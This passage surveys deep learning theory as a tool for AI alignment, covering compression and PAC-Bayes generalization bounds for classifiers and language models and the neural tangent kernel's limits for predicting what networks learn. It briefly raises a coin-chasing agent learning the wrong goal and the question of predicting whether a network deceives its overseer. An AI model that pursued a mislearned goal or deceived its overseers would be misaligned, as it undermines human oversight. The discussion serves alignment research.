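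$$L_D(h) - L_S(h) \le \sqrt{\frac{C \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

With 50,000 training examples and $\delta = 0.05$, describing a network by a billion 16-bit weights gives a cap of 33,300 percentage points. A 1,000-bit description gives a cap of 8.3 points. The cap falls below 100 points once the description fits into about 18 kilobytes. A network with a billion weights can have a description that short if, for example, its weights are a small correction added to the output of a random number generator with a known seed.

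The formula also gives a sensible answer for random labels, which defeated the older bounds. Anyone who has the training images and a network that memorized their labels can recover the labels, so the network's description can't be shorter than the labels themselves. For 50,000 random labels in ten classes, that is about 166,000 bits, which makes the cap at least 107 points and therefore vacuous.

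Sterkenburg and colleagues objected that no theorem connects the simplicity of a single model to good performance. The compression bound still depends on counting models, although it looks like such a theorem. In any given code, at most $2^{1000}$ models can have a 1,000-bit description, so the network belongs to a limited class. If researchers could design the code after training, they could give any network a one-bit description, and the guarantee would be worthless.

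PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea to a random choice among models ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"). Someone fixes a probability distribution $P$ over models, called the prior, before seeing the data. Training then produces another distribution $Q$. One common version of the bound is

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[L_D(h)] \le \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[L_S(h)] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(m/\delta) + 2}{2m-1}}$$

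The KL divergence measures how far $Q$ has moved from $P$. If $Q$ always picks the same model and $P$ gives that model a probability of $2^{-C}$, the divergence is $C \ln 2$ and the formula is nearly the compression bound. Spreading $Q$ over a region of good weights can make the bound smaller, because specifying a region takes fewer bits than specifying one exact point.

### Image classifiers

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained the first informative bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples. They trained networks with 326,000 to 2.4 million weights on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They then added random noise to every weight and used gradient descent to lower the bound, adjusting the weights and the amount of noise in each. More noise usually lowers the divergence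 but raises the training error, so the procedure searches for the best trade-off between the two.

The resulting bounds on the error rate were 16–22%. On random labels, the same procedure gave a vacuous bound of 135%. The bounds apply to the noisy networks, which draw new weights every time they classify an image. These networks misclassified 3.2–3.5% of the test images, about twice as many as the original networks.

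*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) applied the compression idea to ImageNet and got an upper bound of 96.5% on the error rate, compared with 99.9% for random guessing. The paper calls its bounds "far from tight". It estimates that a network with 10% training error and 30% test error would have a sharp bound if it could be compressed to 30 kilobytes, about a tenth of the size the paper achieved. The formula above gives a bound of about 36% for such a network.

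Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, came close to that size by training networks that were easy to describe from the start. They let the weights move only within a small, randomly chosen subspace:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pw$$

The starting weights $\theta_0$ and the matrix $P$ (not the prior) come from a random seed, so only the short list $w$ needs a description. The team rounded each number in $w$ to one of a few levels and encoded the common levels with fewer bits.

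For MNIST, this produced a network with a description of 0.38 kilobytes and an error bound of 11.6%. The bound for CIFAR-10 was 58.2%. For ImageNet, the description shrank to 46.3 kilobytes, but the bound fell only to about 94%. By the formula, a description of that size accounts for about 32 of those points, and most of the rest comes from training photos that the compressed network gets wrong.

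### Language models

Language models posed two further problems. The words in a text are not independent of each other, so *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) treats each document as one example. The usual loss also has no upper limit, because a model can give the actual next word a probability close to zero. The paper limits the loss by mixing the model's predictions with a small amount of random guessing.

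The bound on loss for a compressible version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights was 12.12 bits per token (a word or part of a word). This is lower than the loss from random guessing, which is 15.62 bits. The bound for the ordinary GPT-2 was vacuous, at 70.76 bits.

On new text, however, the ordinary model's loss was 4.35 bits and the compressed model's was 10.53. This means the ordinary model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 1 in 20, and the compressed model about 1 in 1,500. The guarantee is valid, but the compressed model it covers predicts too poorly to be useful, and its text was often ungrammatical.

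Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, needed much less compression because they counted tokens instead of documents. For each token in the training text, they kept the preceding text fixed and considered the model's expected loss if the token were drawn again. The most important quantity in their bound is the length of the description per training token:

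$$\mathcal{C} \approx \frac{N}{D}\, b \ln 2$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of tokens and $b$ the number of bits per weight. The best model for a given amount of computation is trained on about 20 tokens per weight, whatever its size. At that ratio, with 3 bits per weight, $\mathcal{C}$ is about 0.1. In the typical case that Finzi and colleagues work through, the bound adds 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits) to a training loss of about 2, while random guessing gives a loss of 11.

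In tests on the Pythia models, the bound improved with model size because the loss of larger models varied less from token to token and rounding their weights to 4 bits did less damage. However, the two largest terms in the bound stayed the same.

Finzi and colleagues also estimated how much information a model takes in during training from how far its loss was above its final value along the way. The estimated information grew roughly with the square root of the model's size, so the description per token should shrink as models grow. For the Pythia models, this estimate gave a weaker bound than counting bits, but it would give a stronger one at around 20 to 30 billion weights if the trends continued.

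This bound covers a model close to one that people might use, since rounding to 4 bits does little harm. But the guarantee applies only to other ways the training texts might have continued, not to questions that users type in.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) came closer to a useful certificate in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. This kind of training rewards a language model for answers that a program can verify, for example by running tests on code. The team started from Qwen3.5-4B, a public model with four billion weights, and trained a "teacher" without limiting the length of its description. They then trained a "student" to imitate the teacher by adjusting only 16 numbers in each of 249 places in the network. Rounding these 3,984 numbers to five levels gave descriptions of 3,426 to 7,987 bits, less than a kilobyte. The base model adds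 nothing to the description because it was fixed in advance.

The mathematics student has a 7,726-bit description and a training set of 456,285 problems, so the formula gives a gap of 7.7 points. The researchers estimated its training accuracy from 64 sampled answers to each of 4,096 training problems, and allowing for sampling error widens the gap to about 11 points. They also trained students for programming, general knowledge and database queries. Across the four students, the guaranteed accuracy was 6–11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9–51 points above the base model's. The students kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy, but the teachers have no such guarantee.

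The proof assumes that the base model is independent of the training problems. Qwen3.5-4B dates from 2026, and several of the problem collections had been public for years, so the model may already have been trained on some of those problems. A test on public problems has the same weakness.

A language model prompt can have an even shorter description than a student's weights. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, left Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash unchanged and searched for the best prompt for detecting hate speech. Their prior gave natural-sounding prompts a higher probability. The most successful one, "Is this hate speech?", had an error bound of 46.8% and a test error of 11.2%. A much longer prompt, chosen for accuracy alone, had a vacuous bound of 163% and a test error of 14.1%. The 46.8% bound covers the system exactly as someone would use it, but it is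 loose because the search had so few examples.

### Bounds compared with a test set

In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) certify an ordinary network without changing it. They train a second network, the surrogate, that has a good bound of its own, and measure how often the two disagree on unlabelled images. Whenever the original network is wrong, either the surrogate is wrong too or the two disagree. The original's error rate is therefore at most the surrogate's error rate plus the rate of disagreement, with a margin for sampling. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with a compressed surrogate, this gave a bound of 35.1%, while the classifier's test error was 5.8%.

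A test set relies on the same i.i.d. assumption as a compression-based bound but doesn't require compressing the model. With 10,000 labelled examples, the true error rate is at most about 1.2 percentage points above the measured rate, at 95% confidence.

| Bound | Guarantee from the bound | Guarantee from held-out examples |
|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy, two-class MNIST | Error at most 16–22% | About 3% |
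| Bazinet and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Error at most 35.1% | 7.4%, with 10,000 images |
| Madras and colleagues, hate speech | Error at most 46.8% | About 20%, with 160 comments |
| Zhu and colleagues, mathematics | Accuracy at most 11 points below the measured figure | 2.4 points below, with 4,096 problems |

Dziugaite and Roy report the first figure in the right-hand column. The others follow from Hoeffding's inequality at each team's confidence level.

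A bound lets the developer train on all the data, but the amount of data this saves can be tiny. Holding back 256 of the 456,285 mathematics problems would give the same 7.7-point margin as the student's description, and it would work for the teacher too.

Some of the tightest bounds are really test results. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues lowered the CIFAR-10 bound from 58.2% to 16.6% by training a network on part of the data and describing only the changes they made to it afterwards. When they adjusted the method to give the best bound, it made almost no changes to the network, so the bound came from training on some of the data and testing on the rest. They acknowledge this and conclude that such bounds explain nothing about how the network learned. Bazinet and colleagues likewise got their best CIFAR-10 bound, 17.4%, from a surrogate that they had trained on a random part of the data and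 tested on the remainder.

### Rare failures and new distributions

Neither a bound nor an ordinary test set can rule out very rare failures. If a system fails with probability $p$, the chance that it gets through $n$ independent trials without failing is $(1-p)^n$. To exclude a failure rate of one in a million with 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5% when $p = 10^{-6}$:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{10^{-6}} \approx 3{,}000{,}000$$

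A single failure raises the number to about 4.7 million. Ten thousand trials without a failure exclude only rates above roughly 1 in 3,300.

A compression bound needs far more data. For a model with a $C$-bit description and no training errors, the sharper bound becomes $(C\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta))/m$. A model with a 1,000-bit description would need about 700 million training examples to bring the bound below one in a million, and one with a 7,726-bit description, like the mathematics student's, would need more than five billion.

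Distribution shift is a more serious problem, because no amount of data from the training distribution solves it. Suppose a bound limits a model's error to 10% on the training distribution, but a fifth of its inputs in use come from a new source. The model could be wrong about all of those, and its overall error could then be as high as 28%.

A rule with a short description can still depend on a spurious correlation. The rule "look for the metal tag" may well be easier to describe than any rule about cloudy lungs, and would then have the smaller bound. Unlabelled X-rays from a new hospital might not expose the problem either, because if the original network and its surrogate both rely on the tag, they can agree on every image and both be wrong.

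Zhu and colleagues state that their bounds do not hold on a new distribution unless someone has labelled data from it. For the case where such data exists, they prove a second theorem. With $m'$ new problems and $n'$ answers to each, the true accuracy is at most

$$\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n'}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m'}}$$

below the measured accuracy, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The length of the description no longer appears. This is an ordinary test on the new distribution, with a correction for the randomness of the model's answers.

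They applied it by giving each student problems from the other three subjects. On general knowledge, the mathematics student's guaranteed accuracy was 25.9 points above the base model's accuracy. On mathematics, the database student's guaranteed accuracy was 4.0 points below the base model's accuracy. Nobody could have calculated either figure from the students' original bounds.

### What a test set cannot explain

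Many defenders of these bounds value them mainly as explanations. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) say so in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*. Their bound for GPT-2 and Gemma depends on how many sparse autoencoder features the model uses. They concede that a plain test of the model would be "numerically tighter", but argue that it offers "no structural insight". They also report that inputs such as random noise activate many more features than ordinary text, which could serve as a warning. But random noise is an easy case, and this observation does not depend on the bound.

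The best evidence that bounds have explanatory value comes from experiments by Lotfi and colleagues in 2022. A test can show that convolutional networks classify photos better than fully connected ones, but not why. The researchers trained a 500,000-weight network of each type on CIFAR-10 and found that the convolutional network was easier to compress. When they scrambled the pixels, the convolutional network became much harder to compress, and its bound was worse than the fully connected network's. When they shuffled the labels instead, all the error bounds rose to 100%. The convolutional network's advantage therefore seems to come from structure in the photos that its design can exploit.

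They also tested whether networks generalize because of the randomness in their training, as many researchers had suggested. Networks usually learn from small random batches of examples. Training on the full dataset at every step gave nearly the same bounds, with 75.3% on CIFAR-10 compared with 74.7% for random batches, and 11.2% on MNIST compared with 11.6%. This is good evidence that networks can generalize without the randomness.

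Dziugaite and colleagues had warned that a valid bound can track the generalization gap without being related to its cause. These experiments partly answer that objection, because they deliberately changed the data or the network and the bounds changed as the explanation predicts. But the bounds favoured smaller networks, while larger ones usually do better in practice. The bounds also apply to compressed networks, which may not have learned in the same way as ordinary ones.

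Even if compressibility explains why a trained network generalizes, it does not explain why training finds compressible networks. Finzi and colleagues also acknowledge this kind of gap in their own argument. They can infer from how the loss falls during training that a language model contains relatively little information, but they cannot explain why the loss falls that way.

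## The neural tangent kernel and networks that learn features

A theory has to describe the training process to explain why it finds one network and not another that fits the data equally well. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, did this for extremely wide networks by proving that a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), governs how such a network learns. Some alignment researchers hoped to use the kernel to predict, before training a network, which of several rules it would learn.

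### How a gradient turns into a kernel

Training on one example also changes a network's answers to others. Suppose a network $f$ gives an X-ray $x_1$ a score of 0.2, and the correct score $y_1$ is 1. One step of gradient descent on half the squared error moves the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\big(y_1 - f(x_1)\big)\,\nabla_\theta f(x_1)$$

where $\nabla_\theta f(x_1)$ lists how fast the score for $x_1$ would change with each weight. For any other X-ray $x$, a small change in the weights alters the score by about $\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\Delta\theta$, so

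$$\Delta f(x) \approx \eta\,\big(y_1 - f(x_1)\big)\,K(x, x_1), \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')$$

The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The total, $K$, is the NTK. It is large when the scores for two X-rays depend on the same weights in the same way, because correcting one score also moves the other. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $K = 2$, the step raises the score for $x$ by $0.1 \times 0.8 \times 2 = 0.16$. If $K = 0$, the score for $x$ does not change.

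In an ordinary network the gradients change as the weights do, so $K$ is slightly different after every step. To avoid this, one can replace the network with its linearization around the starting weights $\theta_0$:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta) = f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta - \theta_0)$$

This function can still depend on the image in a complicated way. But each weight now has a constant effect on the score, so the gradients never change and neither does the kernel. If the steps are very small, and we measure time so that the learning rate drops out, training on $m$ examples changes the score for any input at the rate

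$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = \sum_{i=1}^m K(x,x_i)\,\big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)$$

This equation has an exact solution. If all scores start at zero and training continues until the model fits every example, the final score is

$$f(x) = K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\,Y$$

Here $K(X,X)$ is the table of similarities between all pairs of training examples, $K(x,X)$ lists the new input's similarity to each training example, and $Y$ holds the labels. The score is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the inverse corrects for examples that resemble each other.

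Statisticians used this formula, called kernel regression, long before deep learning, and they normally chose the kernel by hand. Here the network's architecture determines the kernel, as Halverson (2026) points out in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*.

### Why a very wide network keeps its kernel

A real network is not linear in its weights, but a wide enough one behaves as if it were. The simplest case is a network with one hidden layer of $n$ units, where $w_j$ are the weights into unit $j$, $a_j$ is the weight out of it, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as the ReLU:

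$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{j=1}^n a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x)$$

Taking the gradient with respect to every $a_j$ and $w_j$ gives

$$K(x,x') = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\Big[\sigma(w_j\cdot x)\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x') + a_j^2\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x)\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x')\;x\cdot x'\Big]$$

The kernel is an average over units whose starting weights are random and independent. This average gets closer to its expected value as the width $n$ grows, so two very wide networks start with almost the same kernel even though their weights are different.

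Training hardly changes the kernel of a very wide network, because the wider the network, the less each unit has to change, and so the less the average that defines the kernel changes. Suppose the score has to change by 1 and the outgoing weights are about 1 in size. With 10,000 units, the factor $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.01. If each unit's activity shifts by 0.01 in the helpful direction, each adds 0.0001 to the score and together they add 1. With 100 units, each would have to shift by 0.1.

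Jacot and colleagues proved this for fully connected networks of any depth. As the layers widen, the starting kernel approaches a limit that depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the spread of the starting weights, and it stays there throughout training. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a later theorem for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Under a suitable initialization, the outputs of a wide enough network and its kernel counterpart almost certainly differ by less than any chosen $\varepsilon$, on every input and at every moment of training.

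These theorems explained why gradient descent can train very wide networks without getting stuck, even though the loss is a complicated function of the weights. The squared error is a bowl-shaped function of the network's outputs, and if $K(X,X)$ has an inverse, training reaches the bottom of the bowl whatever the labels are, including random ones. Jacot and colleagues proved that the inverse exists for distinct inputs of equal length and most common nonlinearities, so very wide networks can memorize random labels, much as real ones did in the experiments of 2016.

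### An order of preference among rules

Fitting the training data was never the main question for safety. To see what the kernel implies about new inputs, we can split it into eigenfunctions. An eigenfunction $\psi_j$ is a function that keeps its shape when we average it against the kernel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[K(x,x')\,\psi_j(x')\big] = \lambda_j\,\psi_j(x)$$

Each eigenfunction of the kernel has an eigenvalue $\lambda_j$. We can write any rule the network might learn as a mixture of eigenfunctions. After training for time $t$, the error remaining in each part is proportional to $e^{-\lambda_j t}$, so the network learns the parts with large eigenvalues first. Jacot and colleagues suggested this as a reason to stop training early, before the network fits the slow parts, which may be mostly noise.

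The hospital tag makes a small example. Let $t$ be 1 if an X-ray has the tag and −1 if it doesn't, and let $c$ be 1 for cloudy lungs and −1 for clear ones. Suppose the kernel is

$$K(x,x') = 4\,t\,t' + c\,c'$$

which means that the tag affects the network's gradients twice as strongly as the cloudiness does. On data where the two vary independently, the eigenfunctions are $t$, with eigenvalue 4, and $c$, with eigenvalue 1. After one unit of time, training has removed 98% of the error in the tag part but only 63% of the error in the cloudiness part.

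If we train the network on a single X-ray $x_1$ that has both the tag and cloudy lungs, with the label 1 for pneumonia, "look for the tag" and "look for cloudiness" fit it equally well. For a new patient with cloudy lungs and no tag, the similarity to $x_1$ is $-4 + 1 = -3$, and the similarity of $x_1$ to itself is 5. The predicted score is $-3/5$, so the patient counts as healthy. Adding a healthy X-ray with clear lungs and no tag would not change this. We can therefore use the kernel to predict which rule the network will follow without training it.

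The same mathematics has a Bayesian interpretation. The kernel defines a probability distribution over functions before any data is observed, and kernel regression gives the average function after conditioning on the training labels. A strength of $b$ along the eigenfunction with eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ lowers a rule's log-probability by $b^2/2\lambda_j$. In the example, this lowers the log-probability of the tag rule by ⅛ and that of the cloudiness rule by ½, so the tag rule is more probable before training.

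### The agent that chased a coin

*Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* (2022), a post from a training programme for alignment researchers, tried to apply this. It begins with an agent trained by trial and error to reach a coin in a video game. In training, the coin is always at the end of the level, so "go to the coin" and "go to the end" earn the same reward. If someone moves the coin, the agent's behaviour depends on which goal it learned.

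Whether networks tend to learn the simplest rule depends on how simplicity is defined. The kernel's eigenvalues provide a precise definition because they follow from the network's architecture. Program length is the wrong definition, because some rules with very short programs, such as checking whether an input contains an odd number of ones, are hard for networks to learn.

The post plotted the eigenfunctions for a small network that takes a single number as input, and the later ones were all sine waves. It concluded that this precise notion of simplicity implied "not too much" about alignment. The obstacle was that nobody knew how to translate an abstract question, such as whether a network is deceptive, into a statement about sine waves.

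The kernel gives a prediction for any particular input, including a level with the coin in a new place, so predicting whether an agent will pursue the coin seems easier than predicting whether it will deceive its overseer. The kernel applies most directly to a network that fits fixed labels, because an agent's own choices change the data it learns from. But anyone who can write down that level can also train the agent and run it there. A theory would be most useful for situations that nobody has thought of, and describing those requires a general concept such as "pursues the coin" or "deceives its overseer", which the kernel has no terms for.

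The post suggested a more modest use, which was to check whether the kernel rates a lion in the snow as more similar to a husky in the snow or to a lion on grass. This would be a sensible way to test whether the network relies on spurious backgrounds, at least if the kernel described the trained network well.

In the comments, one of the people behind the post trained a three-layer network on five data points and checked whether the distribution favoured the same values as the network between those points. It correctly preferred a higher value at one bump in the network's curve, but kept preferring higher values up to about 3, though the trained network had no such spike. At a second bump, its preference was in the wrong direction. The experimenter suspected a mistake in the code or in their own understanding, so the test is hardly evidence against the theory, but it does suggest that the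 theory was harder to apply than its formulas make it look.

Paul Christiano found the NTK interesting and thought alignment methods should at least work in the linear regime, where everything the network will use is in some sense present at the start and training only nudges the weights. Researchers often imagine instead that training builds structure up slowly, and he thought he had overlooked some cases like this before. The linear regime is a useful check on his 2018 idea of watching for dangerous machinery while training shapes it.

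He did not think the simplification held for real systems, which have many more training examples than units in a layer and benefit from long training. A proposal that worked only for the NTK would be a hint, but it probably would not carry over directly. More fundamentally, the alignment problem for neural networks seemed to him much like the problem for programs found by random search, so a better theory of neural networks in particular might not help with the hard part.

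### Ngo, Furman and the Othello board

In 2023 the NTK came up again in an online argument about the value of interpretability. Richard Ngo had called interpretability the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning. A commenter named interstice replied that trying to build a theory directly would probably work better, and that most alignment researchers knew too little about attempts such as the NTK. Researchers could then use interpretability to find where the theory fails. If the NTK explained 80% of a model's behaviour, for instance, they could concentrate on the other 20%.

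Ngo doubted that the NTK was the more direct route. As with statistical learning theory, he did not see how it would help connect networks to the structure of the real world. He asked whether anyone had used NTKs to explain why language models can do one real task and not another. Interstice knew of no such explanation, but thought there was a clear way to get one by working out the eigenfunctions for transformers, the architecture behind language models, which nobody had bothered to do.

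Zach Furman, who was trying to work on deep learning theory, brought up a result about the board game Othello. Researchers had trained a language model only on sequences of moves and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, which they could read from its activations with a linear formula. When they changed this representation, the model's predictions changed accordingly, which showed that the model was using it. Furman thought the most striking discovery in interpretability was this match between a model's internals and the process that generated its data. He would be suspicious of any general theory that did not account for it.

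Furman and Interstice then worked out why the NTK does not learn features. Furman first blamed the way the theory treats units as interchangeable random draws from one distribution, but Interstice objected that a linear formula can still pick out particular units after they have been drawn. The difficulty is that a random unit has practically no chance of detecting the state of an Othello board, and under the NTK training does not change the units' functions. Furman agreed that this was probably the best explanation.

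He also thought the independence of the units was a more basic limitation. If at most two units in a layer are ever active together, the units must be coordinated, and independent draws cannot coordinate them. By the end, Interstice recommended the NTK mainly as a baseline, because it shows what a network can do without learning features. Whatever it fails to explain may depend on feature learning.

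### Whether a predictive theory needs features

In feature learning, units inside a network come to respond to things that matter for the task, such as curves, grammar or cats. Interstice argued in *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* (2021) that if units keep their starting functions, a network can have a car detector only if one existed before training, which is extremely unlikely for anything so complex.

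The same problem affects transfer learning, in which a network trained on one task learns a related one from little data. In the NTK limit, the network starts the second task with different outputs from an untrained network but the same kernel. Having seen eyes in the first task helps only if eyes relate to the answer in the same way in the second, and it hurts if the relationship is reversed.

A theory may not need to describe features to predict behaviour. In the discussion of the 2022 post, one participant argued that a prior that gave the same answers as a trained network would be a good account of generalization, whatever happened inside the network, and that networks might just have a slightly better prior than the NTK. Another replied that features are part of what makes networks work, so a prior that accurate would have to account for them somehow.

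For safety, it is fairer to judge the kernel by the first participant's standard, which is how closely its predictions match those of real networks. The hospital wants to know which rule its model will follow, and a kernel that reliably predicted this would be valuable even if it described the hidden layers incorrectly.

In early experiments that Interstice cited, using a finite network's starting kernel in place of ordinary training lowered accuracy by about 0.5% on MNIST, 13% on CIFAR and 18% on part of ImageNet. The gap was smaller for wider networks. A defender of the NTK could still say that it captured most of the performance and needed only a correction.

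### A test with growing amounts of data

*Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, 2022) uses a test that makes this defence much harder. It measures how fast the error falls as the training set grows, rather than comparing accuracy at one size. In many settings the error is roughly proportional to $m^{-\beta}$, where $m$ is the number of training examples. A larger exponent $\beta$ means that the error falls faster as examples are added.

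One experiment compared a convolutional network with two versions of its own kernel at telling dogs from horses in small, realistic images generated by another model. The empirical kernel comes from the network's gradients at its random starting weights, and the infinite kernel is the limit as the network's width goes to infinity. All three used the same scaling and training procedure, so they would be identical if the network were infinitely wide. The last two columns are calculated from the exponents and assume that the trends continue.

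| Method | Exponent $\beta$ | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.307 | 10 times as much | 1,800 times |
| Infinite kernel | 0.213 | 26 times | 50,000 times |
| Empirical kernel at the start | 0.185 | 42 times | 250,000 times |

The kernels fall further behind the network as the amount of data grows, so a correction of a few percentage points cannot close the gap. The result also held when Vyas and colleagues changed the width, learning rate, batch size and stopping rule. The network's exponent stayed between 0.262 and 0.333, and the infinite kernel's never exceeded 0.219.

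The network becomes the kernel at infinite width, so widening it must eventually raise its error towards the kernel's. With 4,000 training images, extra width first lowered the network's error and then began to raise it. The effect was stronger in a second task with 1,000 images of house numbers, where it was feasible to train much wider networks. The network had its lowest error at widths where the theory describes it poorly.

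The researchers then tested whether the kernel did worse than the network because it stayed fixed during training. They computed a new kernel from the gradients of the trained network and fitted it to the same examples, and it did about as well as the network. The change in the kernel during training therefore accounts for the network's advantage. But a kernel taken from a trained network did not match the network's scaling when it was held fixed and applied to training sets of other sizes. Kernels from networks trained on 16,000 and 64,000 images had scaling exponents of only about 0.10.

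The kernel also kept improving for most of training. The network behaved like its starting kernel for roughly the first 140 batches, about half a pass through the data. After that, its behavior diverged from that of the starting kernel, and the kernel improved at a steady rate on logarithmic scales. Earlier researchers had reported that the kernel changes quickly in the first few passes and then settles down, which would have allowed the theory to describe most of training.

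The experiments cover two-class problems with small images, and Vyas and colleagues claim only that such cases exist, not that all tasks behave this way. They also compared each network only with its own kernel, so a different kernel might do better. But one realistic case is enough to damage the alignment hope, because someone who uses the NTK to predict what a network will learn has to know beforehand that the network is not of this kind.

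### Lazy and rich training

Researchers call training "lazy" when the weights and hidden activations barely move, and "rich" when the network learns features. Which kind occurs depends on how the network scales its output. If we multiply the output by a large constant $\alpha$, the unscaled output needs to change by only $1/\alpha$ to move the scaled output by 1. A large $\alpha$ therefore makes training lazy, even in a network of moderate size.

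Simon and colleagues illustrate this with a network of 200 hidden units trained to imitate one with three. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the weights grow during training and cluster around the three directions that the smaller network uses. At $\alpha = 30$, the weights barely move, although the loss still falls. The paper compares the two cases to bending a material. A small force deforms the material proportionally and leaves its internal structure intact, while a larger force rearranges that structure.

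The same choice arises when the width n grows without limit. The NTK comes from dividing the sum over the last layer's units by $\sqrt n$. Dividing by $n$ instead means that, in a layer of 10,000 units, each unit adds 0.0001 times its change to the output, so all of them have to change by about 1 to move the output by 1. If the learning rate is large enough to allow this, an infinitely wide network can learn features. The NTK's limitation therefore comes from how the limit is taken, not from infinite width itself.

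That discovery changed how theorists saw the original result. In 2026 Simon and colleagues, including Arthur Jacot, wrote that the missing features suggest the NTK limit is "not the right one to study". They still see value in linearized networks, because theorists can accurately predict their average test error from the kernel and the data, and can explain why they learn simple functions first. But predictions based on linearized networks often greatly overestimate how much data real networks need, as in the experiments with dogs and horses.

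### A dispute over whether lazy networks stand still

St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, argue that the usual complaint, that networks in the kernel regime do not learn features, is overstated. They measured the last hidden layer of very wide ReLU networks before and after training. The change in each unit approached zero as the width grew, but the combined size of all the changes did not. They also proved that this layer's activations do not stay constant. They conclude that dividing networks into lazy and feature-learning ones may be too simple.

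John Wentworth, who later supervised the 2022 post, had raised a similar objection in 2021. He argued that features might be combinations of many units, as interpretability research often finds, and that a combination could change noticeably even if no single unit did. Interstice conceded that some combinations do change, but expected almost all of them to stay the same. After seeing the accuracy gaps on harder tasks, Wentworth moved moderately towards the view that these networks don't learn features.

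Simple arithmetic shows how both sides can be right. If each of $n$ units changes by $1/\sqrt n$, the combined change (the square root of the sum of squares) is 1 at any width. The activations have a combined size of about $\sqrt n$, so the change is about 1% of the total with 10,000 units and 0.1% with a million. Jacot and colleagues had already noted in 2018 that individual activations hardly vary but that their collective variation lets the lower layers learn.

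Whether this counts as feature learning depends partly on the definition. Either way, the kernel stays fixed, which limits transfer and makes extra data less useful. St-Arnaud and colleagues recommend the NTK as a baseline for very large networks, and interstice eventually reached a similar view.

### Gains for engineers

The most successful product of this research, maximal update parameterization (μP), came from repairing the NTK limit. μP specifies how a network's starting weights, output scale and learning rate should depend on its width. Halverson derives it from three requirements: activations should start at a moderate size, predictions should change at a finite speed, and hidden features should too. In that derivation, the NTK scaling satisfies only the first two.

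With ordinary scaling, the best learning rate falls as a transformer gets wider, so developers have to search for it again at each size. Under μP it stays nearly constant, so they can find good settings on a small model and use them for a large one that they can train only once. Simon and colleagues caution that the theory does not fully explain why this works so well, because it assumes unlimited width, while the width of a real network is much smaller than the number of examples it trains on.

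This is a rare case of deep learning theory changing what developers do, but the gain is in engineering and not in safety.

### Uses closer to safety

Data attribution has a better claim. It asks which training examples led a model to a particular output, which is useful to know when the output is harmful. Kernel regression makes the question easy, because the prediction is a sum with one term for each example:

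$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^m \beta_i\,K(x,x_i), \qquad \beta = K(X,X)^{-1}\,Y$$

One can read off each training example's contribution to a prediction, or remove an example and recalculate. For a real network the kernel is only an approximation, and the table $K(X,X)$ has an entry for every pair of examples, so practical methods need further shortcuts. Simon and colleagues list kernel-based attribution among the ways theory is already useful, but they describe it as a benefit for people who build models and do not say that anyone relies on it for safety.

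The linear picture also seems to fit fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a language model to a new purpose. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning is nearly linear. In experiments from 2022, kernel regression with the gradients of an already trained language model matched fine-tuning on a selection of tasks. This makes sense because the model has already learned its features and needs only small adjustments.

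Developers fine-tune models partly to make them refuse dangerous requests, so a theory of fine-tuning could be valuable. The kernel might predict which other answers will change when a developer trains a model on a given set of examples. But the kernel is computed from a model that has already been trained. Any harmful tendency from the original training would already be built into the gradients, so the kernel could not explain how that tendency arose. The kernel's agreement with fine-tuning on selected tasks also doesn't show that it can predict the rare cases that worry safety researchers most.

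In 2025, researchers used small networks to explore whether a trained network's kernel could reveal its features. This goes beyond the original theory, which concerns the kernel at the start of training. They computed the eigenvectors of the final kernel, each a list with one number per input, and compared them with features they already knew.

One of the networks had to compress 50 artificial features into a smaller hidden layer. The eigenvalues of its tangent kernel dropped sharply at two places, first at the number of features the network could reconstruct and then at the total number of features. The leading eigenvectors lined up with the true features. Another network learned to add numbers modulo 29, so that 20 + 10 gives 1. Such networks solve the problem with waves of different frequencies, and they often memorize the training examples long before they suddenly get new ones right.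 The eigenvalues formed two groups of 56, each the right size for two families of waves. The second group appeared around the 90th pass through the data, when the network began to generalize.

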